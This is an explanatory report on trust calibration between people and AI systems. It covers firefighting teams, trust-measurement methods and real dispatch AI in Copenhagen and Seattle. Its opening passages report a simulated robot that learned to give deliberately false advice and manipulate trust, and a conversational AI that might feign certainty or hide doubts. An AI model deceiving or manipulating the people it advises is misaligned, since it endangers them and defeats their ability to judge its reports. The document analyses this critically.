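If people who distrust a robot fall back on their own judgment, honest advice works better. If they do the opposite of what it recommends, the robot protects them best by giving advice it has calculated to be wrong. In the simulation, a robot that expected people to do the opposite gave false advice, and it could even lower their trust to exploit that reaction. It deceived them because its designers had rewarded it only for the success of the mission. Real firefighters are more likely to ignore an AI they distrust than to do the reverse of what it recommends, so this specific danger may be small, but the simulation shows that a system can learn to mislead people for their own good.

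Guo and colleagues added a bonus to their robot's reward for actions that increase trust. They set the bonus high at first and then reduced it, and report that the robot built trust without a significant loss in performance. This works in their model because trust grows only when the robot's advice proves right. A conversational AI has other ways to gain trust. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* points out that such systems can seem confident, warm and empathetic regardless of their competence, and can sway people by choosing which true facts to disclose. If designers gave a conversational AI the same bonus, it might learn to sound certain or leave out its doubts.

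Webb and Hunt don't address the objection by name, but their framework suggests a reply. An AI that sometimes lowers people's trust in it, and hands difficult decisions back to them, isn't designed simply to win their trust. Its designers also can't avoid influencing trust, because every message that turns out right or wrong affects it. Fernando and colleagues accept that such systems need safeguards against miscalibrated trust, but leave those safeguards to future work.

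The reply is convincing for adjustments that give people better evidence, such as a warning about smoke or a picture from the camera, but much weaker for changes in tone. One useful test is whether an adjustment would still work if the crew knew about it. A shorter message still helps a busy crew that knows why the AI shortened it, whereas feigned certainty works only on people who don't know it is feigned. A fire service could therefore let the AI adapt the timing and length of its messages, but require it to base its stated confidence only on what it has heard and seen.

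There is also a practical reason for openness. In an experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants who saw disclosures of a manipulative AI's tactics were less swayed by it and rated its intentions much lower than other participants did (3.51 on average, compared with 5.02). By the end, when everyone had learned the AI's real aim, trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups. The experiment tested individuals rather than teams, but crew members who discovered that their AI had been managing their feelings might well distrust the next system too.

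### Which methods suit a busy channel?

| Method | Evidence | Demand on the channel during a search |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarization | One experiment with a real, rule-based AI: better use of the AI at first, no better scores | None |
| Calibration training | One experiment with a hidden person as the AI: steadier trust, no better performance | None |
| Coordination training | The same experiment: better handling of the AI's failures | More volunteered information, which may replace questions |
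| Disclosure for each case | One online experiment with a real AI: slightly better decisions, but more overconfident errors followed | None on a display; seconds per message if spoken |
| Procedural checks | Established practice in aviation and surgery; not tested in these experiments | About four seconds per question; longer if someone has to go and look |
| Adaptive trust management | A simulation, two untested proposals and an experiment suggesting that maximum trust is the wrong goal | Could shorten messages, or add unnecessary ones if it misjudges trust |

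Disclosure was tested in the largest experiment, but participants judged strangers' incomes on a computer, which is very unlike searching a burning building. Coordination training was tested in a smaller study with a more relevant setting, where people had to keep a mission going while their supposed AI failed. It also adds almost no training time, so a fire service has little to lose by trying it.

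There is less direct evidence for procedural checks than for the other methods a service could adopt now, but they may be the most important for the few decisions that could kill someone. The other methods leave a tired leader to judge whether the AI is wrong this time. A rule that a person must enter a room before anyone calls it clear protects a casualty inside even if the leader's trust in the AI is badly calibrated, as long as the crew follows the rule.

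Adaptive trust management should wait until researchers can tell distrust from exhaustion in a firefighter who is breathing hard and saying little. Until then, an AI that acts on its estimate of the crew's trust could reassure a crew that has good reason to worry.

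## How are trust and reliance measured?

Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers infer it from what people report, do and say, and from how their bodies react. On the search team, the evidence might look like this:

| Kind of measure | Example | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | After the search, the leader rates how dependable the AI was | Opinions, including those nobody acted on | What people do under pressure, and changes during the search |
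| Behaviour | The leader skips a room after the AI reports "no one seen" | Reliance | The reason for it |
| Speech | A searcher asks a colleague to confirm the AI's report | Doubts and checks as they arise | Doubts that people keep to themselves or share off the channel |
| Physiology | A searcher's heart rate jumps after a warning | Arousal, second by second | Whether the AI, the fire or the stairs caused it |

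### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, has 12 statements about a system. People rate each one from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five of the statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", so researchers reverse those scores before averaging all 12.

Some of the statements are hard to apply to an AI on a radio channel:

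| Statement | Difficulty for the search team |
|---|---|
| "The system is reliable" | The AI may be reliable at logging radio calls but not at finding people in smoke |
| "The system is deceptive" | A false "no one seen" misleads the crew, but not on purpose |
| "The system provides security" | This could mean physical safety or protection from eavesdroppers |
| "I am familiar with the system" | A crew can be very familiar with an AI that it distrusts |

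McGrath, Lack and colleagues, in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), tested the scale on Americans recruited online, who read short stories about AI systems. In one story, an AI assistant had previously recommended a phone plan. Readers told that the plan was good gave the assistant an average trust score of 5.03, and those told it was bad gave 3.38, so the scale registers a large difference in performance. The statement about familiarity correlated only weakly with the others (0.33 to 0.39).

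Jian and colleagues thought of trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, but McGrath and colleagues found that the answers fell into two related groups. A single average can hide this. A firefighter who admires the AI but is also wary of it, and so gives every statement a 6, scores 4.3 after the distrust statements are reverse-scored. Someone with no opinion who answers 4 throughout scores 4.0. Despite the similar scores, the first firefighter may check the AI's reports more carefully, so it makes sense to report trust and distrust separately.

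Twelve questions are too many to ask during a search. McGrath and colleagues also tested a version with three questions, about whether people are confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. This shorter version separated good performance from bad at least as well as the full scale. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* reports that, in a scenario about sorting COVID-19 patients, a single question was as sensitive to changes in trust as two established questionnaires. A crew could answer one question on paper between exercises, but one question can't distinguish trust in the radio log from trust in the cameras.

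Most of these questionnaires were also designed for one person and one machine, or for a team made up only of people. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) examines how sensitive such measures are in mixed teams, because existing surveys may miss what is particular to such teams. The proceedings also include a corrigendum, which anyone using the study's figures should consult. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) presents a scale for trust in a whole team. The difference between trusting the team and trusting the AI matters on a shared channel, since a firefighter may trust the team because he expects his colleagues to catch the AI's mistakes.

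People may also give the answers they think are acceptable rather than their real ones. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists this tendency, called social desirability, among the limits of self-report. For example, a firefighter whose chief has just bought the AI may overstate their trust in it if the chief will see the form.

### Asking soldiers about armed robots

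General questionnaires may also fail to capture what trust means to soldiers. In 2023, the US Department of Defense set up a centre for measuring calibrated trust, and the Army's Armaments Center took on the work concerning weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe collecting data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events:

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
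|---|---|---|
| Table-top wargame | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with those expected in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstrations | 10 | Handled four types of drone, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a simulated four-legged armed robot |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Fought mock battles over three weeks; 11 were in a platoon that used an armed drone |
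| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones; six trained with the armed robot |

The work is relevant because the participants were trained soldiers, many of whom used the equipment in the field. The equipment was imaginary in the first event, simulated in the third and real in the others. Nobody faced a real enemy, the paper gives no measurements of the soldiers' stress, and none of the systems was an AI listening to the squad's radio.

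Mezzacappa and colleagues thought the published scales were unsuitable because researchers had validated them mainly on civilians or on young military personnel with little operational experience. They wrote new questions with advice from staff at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The questions asked soldiers to choose between an AI and a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier, for tasks such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. Such questions make the stakes much clearer than a general statement such as "the system is reliable".

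The new questionnaire did not work as intended. Mezzacappa and colleagues used factor analysis to find groups of questions that soldiers answered in similar ways, with data from 67 participants across three events. One group concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another its dangers, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because its questions expressed trust but counted negatively. The researchers concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust".

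They partly blame questions that asked about two things at once. For example, a firefighter can't give one clear answer to "The AI warns me quickly and accurately" if its warnings are quick but often wrong. This is easy to fix, and a fire service writing its own questionnaire should test it on a few firefighters first.

Equipment failures at the live-fire event also made trust harder to measure. The researchers had divided the soldiers into groups that would see the drone succeed to different degrees, but the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators completed a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues treat the broken drones as important evidence about trust, and they are, but a soldier who loses faith in a fragile drone has learned little about its software's judgment. Questionnaires should measure trust in the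 hardware and trust in the software separately.

The researchers also spent a month with soldiers before, during and after the mock battles. They fixed audio recorders to commanders and operators, clipped body cameras to operators' uniforms and filmed from tripods. These recordings could show what a questionnaire misses, such as an operator who rates a drone highly but keeps asking a colleague to confirm what it sees. The researchers were still analysing them when they published, and the paper gives no results on how much the soldiers trusted the weapons.

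### Do people act on the trust they report?

In McGrath and colleagues' tests, people who reported more trust in the AI also said they were much more willing to follow its advice, even after allowing for how well it had performed in the story they read. But the participants never used the AI, and they rated their trust and said what they would do in one sitting, so some of the agreement between their answers may only reflect a wish to be consistent.

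A test with real pilots gave a different result. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators do four tasks at once in a desktop simulator, which kept them busy but put them in no danger. The tasks included tracking a target and handling communications. The aviators could hand any task to automation, which was set to be right about 70 or 90 per cent of the time. They filled in Jian and colleagues' questionnaire after each of four five-minute trials.

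The aviators' trust scores did not predict how long they used the automation, or whether they turned it on unprompted or accepted it when the screen suggested it. Workload did predict acceptance. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored one. They also used the 70 per cent automation about as much as the 90 per cent version, so their behaviour wasn't well calibrated either.

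With 17 participants, the study could have missed a modest link between trust and use. Beth Hartzler, a research scientist at the defence company CAE USA, reports an experiment in which people did behave more trustingly when they reported high trust on a measure they answered during the task. Asking during the task may work better than asking afterwards, when people have to average several minutes of good and bad moments. Even so, a fire service can't safely rely on a questionnaire instead of watching what its crews do.

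Ranes and colleagues list several behaviors to watch for, including whether people follow a recommendation, hand over a task they could do themselves, override the AI or hesitate after an alert. These behaviors need interpreting. A leader who sends someone into a room after the AI reports "no one seen" may distrust the AI, or may be obeying a rule that a person must enter every room. A searcher who turns back after a warning may have already seen the flames himself.

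Reliance also comes in degrees, as Lee and See point out. A searcher warned about a weak floor may stop, continue along the wall or walk on as before. Testers should decide before the exercise which of these responses count as following the AI, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose the definition that makes the results look better.

Testers need to record these actions even when they know the outcome of the mission. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) advises military testers to examine how people and machines interact, because outcomes alone won't reveal a team's weaknesses. If the search team skips a bedroom on the AI's word and nobody happens to be inside, the search succeeds, but the same decision in the next building could leave a child behind.

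### Counting the errors a team follows

Suppose two teams each receive 200 messages from the AI during a set of exercises. The testers know that 160 of the messages are right and 40 are wrong:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right messages followed | 152 of 160 | 144 of 160 |
| Wrong messages followed | 20 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Under-reliance (right messages rejected) | 5% | 10% |
| Over-reliance (wrong messages followed) | 50% | 25% |
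| All messages followed | 86% | 77% |

A team's reliance on an AI can look well calibrated even when the team follows many of the AI's errors. Team A follows 86 per cent of the messages from an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. These rates are close, but the team follows half of the AI's wrong messages. A team with no ability to tell right messages from wrong ones could match the AI's accuracy exactly by following 80 per cent of its messages at random. Out of 200 messages, it would follow, on average, 128 of the 160 right ones and 32 of the 40 wrong ones.

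A single total can also hide a failure to adjust to conditions. Suppose that Team A received half of its messages in clear air and half in smoke:

| | Clear air | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that are right | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Right messages followed | 84 | 68 |
| Wrong messages followed | 2 of 10 | 18 of 30 |
| All messages followed | 86% | 86% |

The AI's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, but the team kept following 86 per cent of its messages. This is the poor resolution that Lee and See describe. Over-reliance rose from 20 per cent in clear air to 60 per cent in smoke, so the overall figure of 50 per cent does not reflect the rate in either condition.

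### Telling right from wrong, or just saying yes?

Team B follows fewer wrong messages than Team A, but it also follows fewer right ones. It may be better at spotting errors, or it may simply be more reluctant to follow the AI. Signal detection theory, which researchers first developed for tasks such as finding a faint signal in noise, separates the two explanations with these formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

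c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of correct messages that the team follows, and F is the share of wrong messages that it follows. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, 95 per cent becomes 1.64 and 25 per cent becomes −0.67.

Team A: d' = 1.64 − 0 = 1.64, and c = −(1.64 + 0) / 2 = −0.82

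Team B: d' = 1.28 − (−0.67) = 1.96, and c = −(1.28 − 0.67) / 2 = −0.30 (calculated before rounding)

The first measure, d', shows how well a team tells right messages from wrong ones. A team that follows messages at random scores 0. Team B's higher score means it is better at telling them apart, perhaps because its members look for themselves more often.

The second measure, c, shows which way a team leans when it is unsure. It is negative if the team tends to follow the AI and positive if the team tends to reject it. Team A leans much further towards following. Knowing both d' and c helps in choosing a remedy. A team with a low d' needs better evidence, such as the view from a second camera or a quick look into the room. If d' is good but the team leans too far one way, the leader can change the rule for borderline cases.

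A negative c isn't a fault in itself, because it makes sense to lean towards an AI that is usually right. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the best value depends on how many messages are wrong and how much each kind of mistake costs:

Best c = ln[(wrong messages × cost of following one) / (right messages × cost of rejecting one)] / d'

If following a wrong message is as bad as rejecting a right one, the best value for Team A is about −0.84, almost exactly its actual value. Team B's best value is −0.71, so Team B is somewhat too cautious. But if following a wrong message is five times as bad, the best values are 0.14 for Team A and 0.11 for Team B. Both teams are then too ready to follow the AI, Team A by far more.

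If a team follows none of the wrong messages, z has no finite value, so analysts usually adjust the counts slightly. With only 40 wrong messages, a few decisions can shift d' noticeably. Warnings and reassurances need separate calculations, because a combined score would make a team that follows every warning and checks every reassurance look inconsistent, even though it may be behaving sensibly.

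### When the AI says nothing

All of these figures depend on the AI having sent a message, so they leave out reliance on silence. A simple measure for this is:

Share found = hazards the AI missed but the team found / all hazards the AI missed

Suppose the AI gives no warning of ten weak floors in an exercise. Team A finds three of them and Team B finds seven. Team A may be treating the AI's silence as a sign that the floors are sound.

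The floors that the AI misses may also be hard for people to spot, so testers need to know how a similar team does without an AI. If that team finds eight of the same ten floors, having the AI may have led Team A to miss five more floors and Team B to miss one more. If it finds only three, Team A has lost nothing by having the AI, and its poor result reflects the difficulty of the task.

This measure works best in exercises, where the testers know about every hazard. In a real fire, nobody counts the weak floors that both the AI and the crew missed. If the AI misses ten and the crew finds three of them but never learns of the other seven, the crew's recorded score is three out of three instead of three out of ten.

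Testers should also record how often the crew checks for hazards when the AI gives no warning. A searcher who taps every floor will find more hazards than one who waits for a warning, but he may take so long that he doesn't reach the last bedroom.

### Trust calibration distance

The measures so far give a team several scores. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a single one, the trust calibration distance:

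T = best possible reward − reward obtained

The testers assign points to each decision and add them up to get a distance, which is zero if the team made the best decision every time and grows with each worse decision. Longer exercises allow more mistakes, so teams need the same number of messages for a fair comparison.

The result depends heavily on how the testers assign the points. Here are the distances for the two teams, counting only the points they lose through mistakes:

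| Cost of each mistake | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong message: 1; rejecting a right one: 1 | 28 | 26 |
| Following a wrong message: 5; rejecting a right one: 1 | 108 | 66 |
| Following a wrong message: 1; rejecting a right one: 5 | 60 | 90 |

Team B does better if the messages report empty rooms, since believing a false report could leave someone behind, while Team A does better if they warn of weak floors. To use the measure, a fire service has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is. This is a strength, because the service must state which mistakes it most wants to avoid.

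Henrique and Santos calculated the distance for older experiments, including one in which 21 doctors watched recorded colonoscopies and diagnosed growths with help from a real AI. Each correct diagnosis earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, so the best possible total was 8,619. The doctors scored 5,229 alone and 5,979 after seeing the AI's opinion. The AI's own diagnoses would have scored 6,303, so the doctors would have done better by copying it, which suggests that they often rejected correct advice.

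However, the distance measures how far the team fell short of perfection, whether or not miscalibrated trust was the reason. If smoke hides a child from both the camera and the searcher, the distance increases even though no change in the searcher's trust in the AI would have revealed the child.

Henrique and Santos also built an indicator that shows a team whose opinion to trust in each case. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses an answer based on the circumstances and gradually improves its choices by learning from the rewards they earn. The indicator marks an opinion as one to trust if it agrees with the algorithm's answer. On the colonoscopy data, the best of three algorithms reduced the distance from 2,640 to about 761.

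The algorithm acts as another adviser with its own opinion, so the improvement may come from its better diagnoses rather than from better use of the doctors' and AI's opinions. The choice of algorithm also mattered a great deal. Another of the three scored only 4,380 points, fewer than the doctors did alone. Nobody made decisions with the indicator's help, and Henrique and Santos acknowledge that it assumes immediate, accurate feedback, which a search team rarely gets. The distance itself is more useful to a fire service, which can calculate it after an exercise without the algorithm.

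### Speech on the channel

Researchers can analyse radio traffic without interrupting anyone. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide* (Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2023) describes US Army software that combines ten trust questionnaires with an analysis of communication. The software shows who talks to whom and how often, maps the team as a network and counts the kinds of words people use. In one demonstration with simulated data, one crew member accounted for 92 per cent of the messages on a command network over 23 seconds.

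Researchers can use such a burst to decide where to look, but it doesn't show what happened. The crew member may have been correcting the AI or giving unrelated orders. The network map is also less informative for a team with one shared channel, because everyone receives every message. Researchers would have to work out from the words whom the speaker was addressing.

Neubauer and colleagues reported that it was hard to analyse what people said because the automatic transcription available to them was still inaccurate. Newer software is more accurate, but emergency radio remains difficult to transcribe.

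A more useful measure of trust in the AI would be how often people question it, contradict it or ask a colleague to confirm its message. These counts mean little until researchers compare them with the AI's errors. Suppose 40 of the 200 messages are wrong, and two crews each question ten. If eight of the first crew's ten are wrong, that crew is mostly questioning the right messages. If only two of the second crew's ten are wrong, it is doing no better than if it had picked messages at random.

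Speech alone can't show whether a crew believes the messages it doesn't question, because a searcher may ignore the AI without saying so. How much people tell the AI is also a poor guide to trust. Volunteers in Bhatti and colleagues' drone missions told the supposed AI more as their trust in it fell.

### Heart rate, sweat and gaze

Researchers can take physiological measures throughout an exercise without asking participants any questions. *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (Army Research Laboratory, 2020) describes a gunnery simulation in which US researchers used wrist monitors to record heart rate and the skin's electrical activity, which changes with sweating. Crews of three, including West Point cadets, worked with real software for an unmanned combat vehicle, but the vehicle was simulated. The announcement presents the recordings as a useful addition to questionnaires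 but gives no figures to show that they tracked trust.

Ranes and colleagues regard signals such as heart rate as signs of arousal and stress, not direct measures of trust. For example, a firefighter's heart may race after the AI warns of a weak floor, either because he believes the warning or because he thinks it is wrong and has to decide whether to ignore it. The monitor shows much the same reading in both cases.

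The recordings could still help researchers find moments worth examining. If several crew members' heart rates jump just after an AI message, researchers can play back the radio traffic and later ask the crew about it. Eye tracking may be more informative, because it can show whether the leader looked at the camera picture before accepting the AI's report. But looking is a behaviour, so it shows whether she tried to check the report, not whether she trusted the AI.

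### Is calibration the right target?

Some researchers doubt that calibration should be the goal. They argue that trust is part of a relationship in which people and increasingly capable machines influence each other and may have conflicting goals, so designers should focus less on matching people's trust to a fixed level of reliability and more on how well the machine responds when people need something different from it. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), an introduction for people who test AI, also stresses that trust is relational and depends on context, so users and other groups may need different tests.

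This might matter for the search team. Suppose one AI makes 20 errors in 200 messages and never withdraws any of them. Another makes 40, but promptly corrects 30 when searchers object. The first is more accurate, but the second leaves only 10 errors uncorrected. A measure based on each AI's original messages would not include the corrections that make the second one better to work with.

The AI's abilities also vary with the smoke during a search and change with each software update. A relationship in which people notice these changes and the AI accepts corrections could last longer than any particular level of trust.

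These are good reasons not to reduce trust to a single score, but testers still need to count errors. If the leader skips a bedroom because of a false report, someone may be left inside, however responsive the AI is at other times. Testers can account for changing abilities by counting errors separately for smoke and clear air, and restarting the counts after each update.

Besides counting the wrong messages that the team followed, researchers could measure the AI's responsiveness by recording how many of the searchers' valid objections led it to correct itself and how long each correction took. The delay matters because a correction that arrives after five seconds may reach the leader before she sends the searchers to the next room, but after five minutes they may already have left the floor.

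## What happened when AI listened to real emergency calls?

In Copenhagen and Seattle, real AI systems have listened to real emergency calls while trained dispatchers decided what help to send. A caller could die if a dispatcher decided wrongly, so the stakes were higher than in almost any experiment described so far, although the dispatchers were in no danger.

Unlike a search team's radio channel, an emergency call connects one caller to one call-taker, usually without a camera, and the AI's message appears only on the call-taker's screen. The message takes up no air time, but no colleague can hear and correct it. The caller knows far more than the AI about what is happening in the room, but may be unaware that an AI is listening.

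### The Copenhagen trial

When someone's heart stops, the caller may need to start chest compressions long before an ambulance arrives, so the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from a frightened caller's description. Dispatchers miss up to a quarter of arrests during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review.

Researchers in Copenhagen hoped to reduce this number with software that listened to the calls. One neural network turned speech into text, which a second program classified as being about a cardiac arrest or not. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the software gave no reasons for its classifications. The researchers first tested it on recordings of past calls and published the results in 2019. It recognised 84.1 per cent of the arrests, about ten percentage points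 more than the dispatchers had.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) then tested whether the same software helped dispatchers during live calls. From September 2018 to December 2019, the software estimated the probability of cardiac arrest every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. If the probability passed a threshold, the software could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. If they accepted an alert, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately, but they were free to ignore it.

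| | Software, recorded calls | Software, live calls | Dispatchers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 84.1% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly left unflagged | 97.3% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | – | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The software was as accurate on live calls as on recordings, and it recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did. But most of its alerts were false because arrests, like the weak floors in the earlier example, are rare. Only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls it processed were about arrests, and it produced about 940 correct alerts and 4,370 false ones. It flagged 2.6 per cent of the calls that were not about arrests, and that rate would have had to be below 0.6 per cent for half of its alerts to be correct.

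In the trial, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert or the software hid it. Blomberg and colleagues randomised 5,242 calls in this way, then excluded most of them because the patient turned out not to have had an arrest. They compared the remaining 654:

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
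| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.15 for recognition). Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared. When the software hid its alert, they recognised the arrest 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. Most dispatchers seem to have recognised the arrest at their own pace, whether or not they saw an alert.

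Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts. They write that they should have trained the dispatchers more and that the software needs to produce fewer false alerts. They also suggest that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

### Why didn't accuracy lead to better decisions?

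The alerts could also have raised recognition by at most about 9.5 percentage points, less than the ten-point difference the researchers had used to plan the size of their trial. The trial compared only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5 per cent of these unaided, compared with 77.5 per cent of all arrests. The software mostly detected arrests that people also found easier to recognise.

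The trial was too small to show whether the alerts helped. A rough calculation from the results puts the true effect anywhere between a loss of two percentage points and a gain of seven in the share of cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognized. The alerts may have done nothing, or they may have helped dispatchers recognize most of the arrests they would otherwise have missed.

Dispatchers who ignored alerts had some reason to, because 82 per cent of the alerts they saw were false. The whole centre received about five alerts a day, of which roughly one was correct, so an individual dispatcher would seldom have seen one prove correct. The software gave no reasons, so a dispatcher who thought the patient was breathing couldn't tell what had triggered an alert. An alert that included the caller's words, such as "he's sort of gasping", might have prompted the dispatcher to ask another question.

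If the dispatchers had followed every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or 28 for each additional arrest. This would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 per cent. The extra responses might be worthwhile, since a patient in cardiac arrest is likely to die without prompt help, but another patient may need one of those ambulances. The emergency service should decide this in advance instead of leaving it to a dispatcher in the middle of a call.

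Recognising more arrests would not have helped every patient. In both groups, dispatchers began giving instructions for chest compressions in only about seven in ten of the arrests they recognised, for example because some callers couldn't reach the patient.

Dispatchers agreed with 93 per cent of the correct alerts they saw and 90.5 per cent of the correct alerts hidden from them, so agreement on its own is weak evidence of reliance. Without the hidden alerts for comparison, the 93 per cent could have passed for a high level of trust, and the trial might have looked like a success.

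The trial also can't show whether dispatchers relied on the absence of an alert. The software missed about 170 arrests, but the researchers randomised only calls that triggered an alert. During the trial, dispatchers had little reason to find a blank screen reassuring. The software might have found no arrest, hidden its alert, or not been running, as happened for a quarter of calls because the servers were too small. In routine use, with reliable servers and no hidden alerts, a dispatcher might stop asking about the patient's breathing because the screen was blank.

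This software is now old, and newer speech recognition would probably mishear fewer callers, but that alone would not make dispatchers act on its alerts. There is still little research on this use of AI. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review published in July 2026, included only three studies on recognising arrests or activating the emergency response.

### AI prompts on Seattle's medical calls

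Seattle uses AI for almost the opposite purpose, to identify callers who may not need an ambulance quickly. The newspaper investigation *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) revealed the details. The AI comes from the Danish company Corti, whose software had already been used in research on detecting cardiac arrest. The Seattle Fire Department first used it to check how dispatchers had handled completed calls.

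Since December 2023, the AI has also sent prompts during live calls. It listens to every 911 medical call, and if it classifies one as suitable for a nurse line in Texas, it shows the dispatcher a message. The nurses can give advice, arrange other care or order an ambulance, but the ambulances they order don't have to meet the city's usual response times, so the decision to transfer a caller can have serious consequences. In 2022, before the live prompts existed, a 71-year-old woman named Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance ordered through the nurse line and was later found dead in her apartment.

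Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, told Beekman that dispatchers have the final say and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti also said its role is to support dispatchers, not override clinical judgment. Neither reply shows how often dispatchers follow the prompts.

There is some indirect evidence from Seattle. In a 2024 Corti news release, Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, credited the prompts with a 50 per cent increase in calls sent to the nurse line, a figure the department later corrected to 32 per cent. If the prompts caused the increase, the AI influenced dispatchers in Seattle more than those in Copenhagen. One possible reason is that a transfer leaves a busy dispatcher with one less call to handle, whereas a cardiac arrest alert gives her more to do. But Seattle has reported no comparison with calls on which the AI's prompts were hidden, and transfers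 might have risen anyway as dispatchers got used to the nurse line, which had opened only in 2022. The increase also doesn't show whether the right callers were transferred.

Sayre had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates, but they did not. Suppose one dispatcher transfers 10 per cent of callers and another 20 per cent. If the prompts raise both rates by 32 per cent, the rates become 13.2 and 26.4 per cent. The gap between the dispatchers grows, and whether a caller gets an ambulance would still depend heavily on who answers the phone.

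Sayre also co-authored the Copenhagen trial, which found that accurate alerts don't necessarily change decisions. Yet at a symposium in 2025, he said that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. Transfers increased but consistency didn't, which seems a weak basis for that step.

### Callers whom the software may misunderstand

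The AI may also work less well for some callers than for others. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) revealed in November that a city technology officer had warned the Fire Department about this in 2019. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but apparently little was done about them. Her memo warned of bias based on accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026).

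Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter co-written by a computational linguist, similarly argues that developers need to evaluate speech software on the different ways people speak, because it doesn't work equally well for everyone. This is a general argument, not a measurement of Corti's system, but it is plausible. Whisper made about seven times as many errors on accented speech as on a standard reading test.

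Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told a council committee in September 2026 that the prompts depend on the caller's words, pace, tone and tenor (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). So besides mishearing words, the software might treat someone who speaks slowly or flatly because of a disability as less urgent than another caller with the same symptoms.

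The harm from such errors depends on what the AI is for. In Copenhagen, if the software failed to understand a caller, the dispatcher might not get a useful alert. In Seattle, the dispatcher would decide as usual if a prompt failed to appear, but a mistaken prompt could send a seriously ill person to the nurse line. Equal accuracy in detecting cardiac arrest would therefore not show that Seattle's prompts are fair.

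An overall error rate can also hide the problem. Suppose the AI wrongly suggests the nurse line for 2 per cent of most callers, but for 8 per cent of a group that makes up a tenth of all callers. The overall rate is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 per cent

which looks much like the rate for the majority, although callers in the smaller group are four times as likely to be affected.

City officials replied that human dispatchers make the final decisions and are trained to be fair, according to NewsBreak's partly AI-written summary, *Experts urge review of AI*. Dispatchers are a safeguard because they can ask callers to repeat themselves. But a dispatcher who also struggles with a caller's accent will find it hard to notice that the AI has misheard the caller, and may be more tempted to accept its suggestion.

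### What remains unmeasured

The Copenhagen researchers could check the software's alerts against a national register of cardiac arrests. They reported patients' age and sex, but not how well the software worked for callers with different accents or disabilities. Seattle doesn't track how long patients wait for ambulances that the nurses order, so it lacks even a basic check on some of its transfers. Scoggins told the committee that these calls "are now out of our system", so a dispatcher who wrongly accepts a prompt may never find out.

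In its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program*, the City of Seattle promises to keep evaluating accuracy, to evaluate "through an equity lens" and to provide public documentation. Yet in May 2026, more than two years after the live prompts began, the Seattle Fire Department had no figures to share on whether the prompts improved outcomes for callers. The department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment*, from August, covers a pilot called "Corti Assistant", which may be a different tool.

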